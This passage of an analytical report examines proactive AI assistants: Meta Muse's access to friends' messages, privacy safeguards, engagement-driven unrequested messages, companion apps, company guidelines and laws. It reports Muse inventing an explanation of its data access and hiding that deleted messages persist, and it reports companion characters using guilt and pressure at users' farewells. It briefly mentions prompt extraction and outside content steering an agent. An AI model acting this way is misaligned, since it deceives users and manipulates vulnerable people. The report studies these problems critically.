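The dispute became harder to resolve because Muse first told Aten that it had read his notifications, which Reece says it made up. ChatGPT similarly claimed in 2024 that it had messaged a user first. Both explanations were plausible, but neither was evidence of what had happened.

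The technical evidence favors Meta on whether Muse could have opened the database with Full Disk Access off, but it doesn't establish how Muse got the contents of Aten's messages. He could have granted the access earlier and forgotten, or Muse could have obtained the text some other way. For example, Meta says Muse can ask for permission to record a Mac's screen, and an app with that permission could read messages in an open window without opening the database. There is no evidence that this happened to Aten.

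Many people didn't believe Meta anyway. Days earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that the company misled consumers about how it handled their data, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Reece, who thinks Meta is probably right about the texts, expects that no amount of technical evidence will reassure people.

### People who never agreed

The sister who wrote on Signal hadn't agreed to anything either. She chose an encrypted service to write to one person, but an assistant she may never have heard of also learned about the message.

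*Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a *WIRED* report that Muse has an instruction to keep a "page for every person in the user's life." Karan Joshi, the AI safety researcher who extracted the instructions, called this "honestly pretty creepy." The pages also cover ways to strengthen the user's relationships, according to *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (Tech Times UK, 2026). That could benefit the friends too, by helping the user remember an allergy or answer a neglected message. But the friends can't check whether their page is accurate, and *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points out that non-users can't opt out.

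Avoiding Muse does little to keep a person out of these files. The roughly 10 million early account holders in the US and Canada are about 2.6% of the population. If a person has 50 regular correspondents, and each has a 2.6% chance of using Muse, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.974^50, or about 73%. If only half of Muse users let it read their messages, the chance that at least one correspondent does so is still 48%. Friends often adopt the same apps, so the real figure will vary a lot from person to person.

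Members of the same household share even more. An assistant that checks a joint bank account for a payment to the plumber might find that the user's wife has paid a divorce lawyer. An assistant that considers only its user's interests would have a strong reason to mention this, but the wife never agreed to let an assistant reveal it. The assistant therefore needs a separate rule about other people's secrets.

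A speaker in a shared room can also announce private news to visitors, such as a clinic's call about the user's son, who might have wanted to keep it to himself. The London robot that waited until its user was alone had to use cameras and microphones to work out who was in the room, so it collected information about visitors to protect the user's privacy. A speaker that listened for chances to help would also process visitors' conversations without waiting for a wake word.

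Smart glasses extend the problem beyond the home, and Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses. These devices can sense both the wearer and the people and places around them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers on them and lists privacy, social acceptability, energy use and delay among the constraints on everyday use. A stranger on a train may not notice that the passenger opposite is wearing a camera, whereas someone who sends an email knows who will receive it.

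### How far an assistant resembles a secretary

Secretaries have long read their bosses' mail, and few people object. A secretary might open a hundred letters to find the three that matter, learn a lot about the boss's family, and say, "Your sister is still waiting to hear from you." Simo appeals to this kind of service by comparing Pulse to the human assistants of wealthy people.

The comparison shows that useful initiative has always depended on wide access, and that whether reading someone's mail is intrusive depends largely on what people expect. The boss handed over the mail, so the reminder about the sister is no surprise. People who write to a busy executive also know that a secretary may read the letter first. Someone texting a friend on Signal doesn't expect a third party to read the message.

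A good secretary is also discreet, and wouldn't mention in a meeting that an employer had paid a divorce lawyer, or perhaps bring it up at all. An assistant could learn similar discretion, but the user can't judge this beforehand by interviewing it or considering its past employers.

The comparison is weaker on scale, because a flaw in an assistant can expose millions of people's mail, while a dishonest or careless secretary can expose only one office's. Wilkins describes *404 Media*'s reporting that Meta engineers found a serious vulnerability in Muse and fixed it shortly before the launch. A Meta insider told the outlet that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account of what colleagues believe, but the potential harm is large enough to take seriously.

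A digital assistant that keeps written notes also retains more than a secretary does. Secretaries forget most of what they read, and very few would take hourly notes on quarrels among the boss's friends. Written notes are more reliable than memory, so the assistant is better at recalling an allergy, but they also let a hacker, a court or a curious spouse read years of details that a secretary would have forgotten.

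The employer is the third difference. A secretary usually works for the boss or for the same organization, and can lose the job for betraying a confidence. An assistant runs on systems that a separate company designs and controls. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis from a US privacy group, warns that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest that the software has a duty to act in the user's best interest. A company could accept such a duty by contract, or a law could impose one, but calling the product a personal assistant doesn't create it. (What the company might gain from the messages is a further question.)

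### Reading less and keeping data closer

The surest protection is for the assistant to read less. Choosing which apps it can open helps, but access to a whole app is often much broader than the task requires. To check whether the user has paid the plumber, the assistant only needs the bank to confirm whether $240 has gone to the plumber's company since the invoice arrived. The bank could answer yes or no without revealing anything about the divorce lawyer.

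Banks would have to offer this kind of access, but some are moving toward blocking it. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let agents access customer accounts and act on customers' behalf. That protects the accounts, but it also rules out a safe and narrow form of access. Phone makers could more easily improve notification permissions by asking users to pick individual apps, so that an assistant could see airline alerts but not Signal notifications.

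Local processing keeps the data away from the company. A program on the user's phone could read all 1,200 emails and send only the invoice to a larger model on a server. The phone's model would have to be good enough to recognize what matters, because anything it missed would never reach the larger model. Local processing also doesn't stop users from being surprised by what the assistant brings up. The Signal reminder would probably have upset the employee even if the data had never left her phone, though it would have been a less serious privacy problem.

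Encryption can give similar protection to data on a company's servers. Meta said at launch that later in 2026 it would introduce a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key, so that even Meta can't read the data. TIME noted in October that this version wasn't yet available. Neither method helps a friend who wants no record kept about them, because the user's assistant still has one.

Users who are surprised by a message are less likely to become suspicious if it includes its source. If the assistant writes "Your sister's Signal notification from Tuesday is still unanswered", the user can see how it knew, and a link to the notification setting would let them turn off that access. The source has to come from a log, kept by ordinary software, of what the assistant opened. If the model writes the explanation itself, it may invent one, as Muse did for Aten. A reliable log would also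 expose invented bank balances, because it would have no record of the assistant opening an account.

Deletion can correct a mistake afterward, but only if it covers every copy. Meta says users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things, but TIME found that the original message may stay in the chat and that Muse's instructions forbid it from telling users this. Keeping the message is defensible, since a user might want Muse to stop using a fact without losing the conversation. Hiding that it remains is much harder to defend, because someone who believes the message is gone won't think to delete it.

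Facts can also spread beyond the user's files. Muse's instructions describe agents on different virtual machines teaching one another through "shared lessons". Meta told TIME that it removes identifying details and uses the lessons to improve the product, rather than passing them directly between users' machines. A lesson such as "send travel reminders earlier" is probably harmless, but a user who tells Muse to forget a trip has no obvious way to withdraw what the company learned from it.

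The last safeguard is to check information on its way out. Meta runs a separate agent, Sentinel, on each user's virtual machine, and Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Anthropic says it designed Duet's leak classifier, together with special instructions to the model, to reject requests to share the strictest tier of sensitive information. Anthropic also keeps passwords and sign-in tokens where Duet can't see them, which is safer still because Duet then has no way to leak them.

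An assistant should almost never send anyone a password, but whether it should share most other private facts depends on who will receive them. A dentist may need to know what medication the user takes, but a plumber doesn't. If the assistant asks the plumber for more time to pay, it might explain that the user is short of money until Friday, which is true and relevant but possibly humiliating. To catch this, a classifier would have to predict what the user would want that particular person to know.

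Such checks also mainly keep an assistant from sharing information with the wrong person. They probably would not have stopped the Signal reminder, because it went only to the woman who had received her sister's message.

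## Whose purpose an unrequested message serves

A company that runs a proactive assistant may gain whenever a user responds to a message, whereas a secretary gains nothing by interrupting the boss one extra time. The user might stay longer, buy something, reveal more about themselves or put off canceling a subscription. Because the company also decides how readily the assistant makes contact, it has a conflict of interest even if most of the messages are useful.

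The conflict affects messages that the user is unlikely to want. Under the expected-utility rule, with the earlier utilities for the plumber's invoice, the assistant should ask when 9*p* − 2 is above 0, which means *p*, the probability that the user wants help, is above 0.22. If the company also counts a gain to itself worth 1 on the same scale for each message, the assistant will ask when 9*p* − 2 + 1 is above 0, which means *p* is above 0.11. With a gain of 2, it will ask however unlikely the user is to want help.

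The company's gain leads the assistant to send additional messages, those for which *p* is between 0.11 and 0.22. There may be many of these, because a mailbox contains far more doubtful cases than clear ones. Messages the user probably wants are unaffected, since the assistant would send them anyway.

The conflict can also make an assistant too quiet. If each message costs the company 1 more than it earns, the threshold rises to 0.33, and the user misses some reminders worth having. Whether a company sends too many messages or too few probably depends on how it makes money. Advertising income tends to grow with the time people spend using the assistant, but a fixed monthly fee doesn't, so a company that relies on subscriptions mainly needs people not to cancel.

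OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) fits the subscription case. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That measure is reasonable for an assistant that waits to be asked, but a proactive assistant can bring people back by messaging them every morning, so their return is weaker evidence that it helps them.

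### Service, promotion and bringing people back

An assistant can send an unrequested message to help with the user's own affairs, to promote something, or to bring back a user who has been away. "The plumber's invoice is due tomorrow" helps the user. "I could pay bills like this for you on the $20 plan" is promotion. "You've been quiet this week. How's the new kitchen?" is probably an attempt to bring the user back.

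The trigger often identifies the last kind of message. The invoice has a due date whether or not the user has opened the app lately, but the question about the kitchen was sent only because the user hadn't opened it. Promotion is harder to distinguish from service, since the paid plan might suit this user. A single message can also do both, for example if the invoice reminder opens on a screen that advertises the paid plan.

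The purpose an unrequested message serves may not even be the assistant company's own. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found with simulated users that outside content can steer what a proactive agent recommends.

### Alexa's "by the way" suggestions

Alexa has often followed its answers with suggestions that begin "By the way". The user started the interaction, so these suggestions aren't strictly proactive contact, but they involve the same conflict of interest.

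Amazon's *Latent Goal Discovery* gives a good example of the feature at its best. A customer asks how long to steep tea, and Alexa says five minutes and offers to set a timer. Two Amazon engineers quoted by Slashdot explained that a deep-learning model determines whether to add a suggestion, based on the conversation and the customer's past behavior, including how often they respond to such suggestions. The engineers welcomed the feature because it "aids discovery of Alexa's skills" and makes Alexa more useful.

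With the tea, discovery and usefulness coincide. They came apart for a customer quoted by Bloomberg, who complained that Alexa followed quick questions almost every day with an offer of birthday gift ideas, "so you can buy more things from Amazon". The passage appears in Pixel Envy's *Internal Amazon Documents Indicate Limitations in User Exploration of Voice-Controlled Devices*. (The wording is presumably the customer's parody, not Alexa's.)

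Amazon had a commercial reason to encourage people to use Alexa more. In some years, 15% to 25% of new users were no longer active in their second week, according to internal data that Bloomberg reported and Slashdot reproduced. Concerns about keeping users recur in planning documents from 2018 to 2021. This doesn't prove that Amazon added the suggestions to keep users. Someone who only sets timers might be glad to learn what else the speaker can do, but a customer who ignored gift ideas one day doesn't need to hear about them again the next.

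The suggestions were also hard to turn off. The Tom's Guide article *Alexa's annoying suggestions can be turned off* describes how its writer searched every menu in the Alexa app without success. An Amazon representative then told the writer to say "Alexa, stop by the way," which worked immediately. Amazon had given users control, but few would guess the phrase, and the company had little commercial reason to publicize it.

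### Meta's follow-up messages

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was working on chatbots that could message people again after a conversation ended. People make these chatbots with AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating characters with their own personalities and memories. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the project aimed to get people to come back and keep coming back.

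Training guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor on the project, included a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". According to TechCentral.ie, it might ask whether the user had a new favorite soundtrack or offer recommendations for a movie night. Meta confirmed that it had tested follow-up messages.

It also let a chatbot send only one follow-up, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, according to The Decoder. That is stricter than most marketing email. But if the limit applied to each chatbot separately, someone who chatted with ten of them could receive ten follow-ups in two weeks.

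The limits make follow-ups less annoying but don't change their purpose. Sending five messages is some evidence that a person likes the character, so a follow-up is less likely to be unwelcome. But these people are also the most likely to reply, so a company that only wanted more conversations would choose them too.

A film fan might well enjoy hearing from the Maestro, but the message was prompted only by the user's silence, not by anything the user needs to know. If the user had asked about a film and the Maestro wrote that it was opening nearby on Friday, the message would have a reason beyond that silence. These tests took place a year before Meta launched Muse, so they don't show how Meta decides when Muse should write.

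### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika offer conversation with a character that acts as a friend or partner, and some of these characters message first. The conflict of interest is probably strongest in these apps, because the conversation is the product. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

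The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from the ends of conversations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' farewells with emotional pressure. The characters made users feel guilty, hinted at something users would miss, or described physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. A message sent the next day to bring a user back could use the same tactics, but the audit didn't test such messages.

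Evidence on loneliness is mixed. The same work describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But the researchers told people to chat every day, so the trial can't show what happens when an app determines how often people chat.

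Studies of people who chose AI companions for themselves find both relief and dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user said that talking to chatbots made each day easier to get through, while another said that relying on them interfered with seeking help from friends, family or professionals.

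Cause is hard to establish from such accounts, since lonely people may already use companions more. None of this evidence isolates the effect of a companion that writes first. Researchers could measure that effect by randomly withholding its unrequested messages, as with reminders, and comparing users' loneliness and time spent with other people.

A message such as "I missed you" presents contact as something the character needs, so a user who ignores it may feel that they are neglecting a friend. This is worrying because earlier research on Replika found that emotional dependence often involves seeing the chatbot as having needs that the user must meet.

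Some people want a chatbot to check in. In *Optional Proactive Messages from ChatGPT*, a member of OpenAI's forum asks for occasional greetings, questions about how things are going and follow-ups on projects, and offers to pay for them. We can't tell from one request how many people agree, but it shows that a message with no practical purpose can still be welcome. The writer also proposes a sensible safeguard, leaving the feature off until the user turns it on.

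### Contact meant to reduce use

Some unrequested messages encourage people to stop chatting. In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing a pop-up during long sessions that says "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Neither of its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", mentions stopping. OpenAI gave no figures on whether the reminders shorten sessions.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that users can choose how much time they spend with Claude in a day before a break reminder appears. They can also set quiet hours, during which they see a note if they open Claude, saying that they had reserved this time for something else. These quiet hours discourage the user from contacting the assistant, unlike the ones described earlier, which stop the assistant from contacting the user.

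Both of Claude's controls are optional, and people can click past them. This respects the user's choice but limits the effect, because the people who turn the reminders on have already decided to watch their time, while someone who has lost track of it may never open the settings. ChatGPT's pop-up can reach that person, but it also interrupts others who are happily working.

OpenAI promised that Pulse, which delivered one set of cards a day, was "Meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". In OpenAI's example, the set ended with "That's all for today", unlike a feed that never runs out. On the same screen, Pulse listed subjects for the next day and asked what else the user would like to see. This helped people steer Pulse, but it also gave them a reason to return every morning, and the promise limited only how long each visit lasted.

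### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their models should do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or upselling as a goal (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user on the free plan is thinking of upgrading but is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough.

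OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this rule as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" matters a lot because OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial. The most recent update, on August 18, 2026, clarified the rules on relationships with teenagers, among other things. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the rule on revenue.

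The October version also covers reliance. The assistant may not form a relationship that weakens a user's desire for human company, or escalate emotional closeness unprompted. When a user says goodbye, it should say goodbye back. Even asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?" in reply counts as a mistake, so the farewells in the companion audit would break the rules.

The Spec gives only a few examples about unrequested help, and they are cautious. If a live video shows someone working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the assistant should warn them. If a cook walks away from a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing until dark smoke rises from the pan. It also shouldn't make unsolicited personal remarks, such as telling a student that the television must be distracting.

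OpenAI's models don't always follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 prompts and found compliance between 72% and 89%. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts also cover only text conversations and leave out agents, so we can infer little from the scores about how Dots behave.

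A larger gap is that the Spec, according to OpenAI, describes the model and not the whole product. A model could follow every rule about upselling while the product around it ran every morning and sent a notification each time. For a proactive assistant, how often it runs may matter more than anything in the message.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and it is fine for Claude to just supply it.

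The constitution is more supportive of unrequested help. It calls for Claude to be forthright, which means offering information a person would want but didn't ask for, unless there is a good reason not to. This supports telling a user about the forgotten invoice but leaves open whether Duet should interrupt their dinner to do so.

A person's considered judgment of a message is a better standard than whether they click on it, but it is much harder to observe. An assistant could learn more about it by occasionally showing the user a month's messages together and asking which kinds they want to keep receiving. People may judge a list more calmly than each notification as it arrives.

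### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they aren't. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of a continuing interaction that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

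The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and ordinary voice-controlled speakers that don't build a relationship with the user. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage excessive engagement, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law thus requires some messages that interrupt use, but doesn't prohibit messages meant to increase it.

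New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. One feature in the law's definition of an AI companion is that it asks unprompted questions about emotions. The law allows such questions, but a system that asks them is more likely to fall under its rules.

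Older laws on unsolicited messages mostly concern selling. The US CAN-SPAM Act lets companies send marketing email without permission, but they must include a way to opt out and honor opt-out requests within ten business days. Messages about an existing transaction are largely exempt. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company sends marketing by electronic mail, except when it offers similar products to existing customers. In the US, calls that use an artificial voice generally need the recipient's prior consent, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices.

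These laws cover promotion much better than they cover attempts to bring a user back. The Maestro's question about soundtracks isn't an advertisement and arrives in an app, so CAN-SPAM probably doesn't apply to it. A company could so face stricter rules for emailing a discount than for having a character ask a lonely user how they are.

### Would the company send it if it shortened the visit?

To identify whose purpose a message serves, it can help to ask whether the company would still send it if the message shortened the user's time with the product.

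The test works well on easy cases. A flight delay warning is just as worth sending if the traveler reads it in five seconds and puts the phone away. Alexa's tea timer passes for the same reason, and break reminders pass because they are meant to make people pause. The Maestro's follow-up question fails because it would defeat the project's reported aim if it led people to chat less.

The test misjudges other messages, mostly because time is only one of the things a company can gain:

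| Message | Result | Why the result is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "Here are some birthday gifts you could buy" | Passes | The company earns money from the sale, however short the visit |
| "Connect your bank so that I can check your bills" | Passes | The company may gain data, though the user may also gain useful reminders |
| "Your daily summary is ready" | Passes | A ten-second visit every day can still keep someone subscribed |
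| "Time for your Spanish conversation", which the user signed up for | Fails | The user wants to spend the time |

A break reminder could mislead in the same way. If a company sent reminders only to subscribers whose heavy use cost it more than their monthly fee, the reminders would pass the test but would mainly save the company money.

A better question is whether the company would send the message if it gained no time, money, data or renewed subscription from the response. In the earlier calculation, this sets the company's gain to zero and returns the threshold to 0.22. The Spanish lesson now passes because the learner wants it, and the daily gift ideas fail unless the customer has shown some interest in them. The question has to apply to each message separately, because no company would run the whole service for nothing and earning money from a useful message isn't a fault.

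Even this version doesn't show whether a message is good for someone. A lonely user may sincerely want a companion to write every evening, and a company with nothing to gain might agree to send the messages, yet the habit could still leave the user with fewer friends. Deciding that case requires evidence of how the messages affect people.

Users also can't run the test themselves, because they never see how a company chooses its messages. A company that ranks possible messages by a score that includes replies or return visits can remove those terms and see which messages drop out. This is harder if it has trained the model on people's reactions, because the preference for replies is then part of the model and can't simply be deleted. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI didn't explain where the phrases came from,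 but a model can learn such habits without anyone intending it. To find them, a company would have to compare the messages its assistant sends with the ones users later say they were glad to receive.
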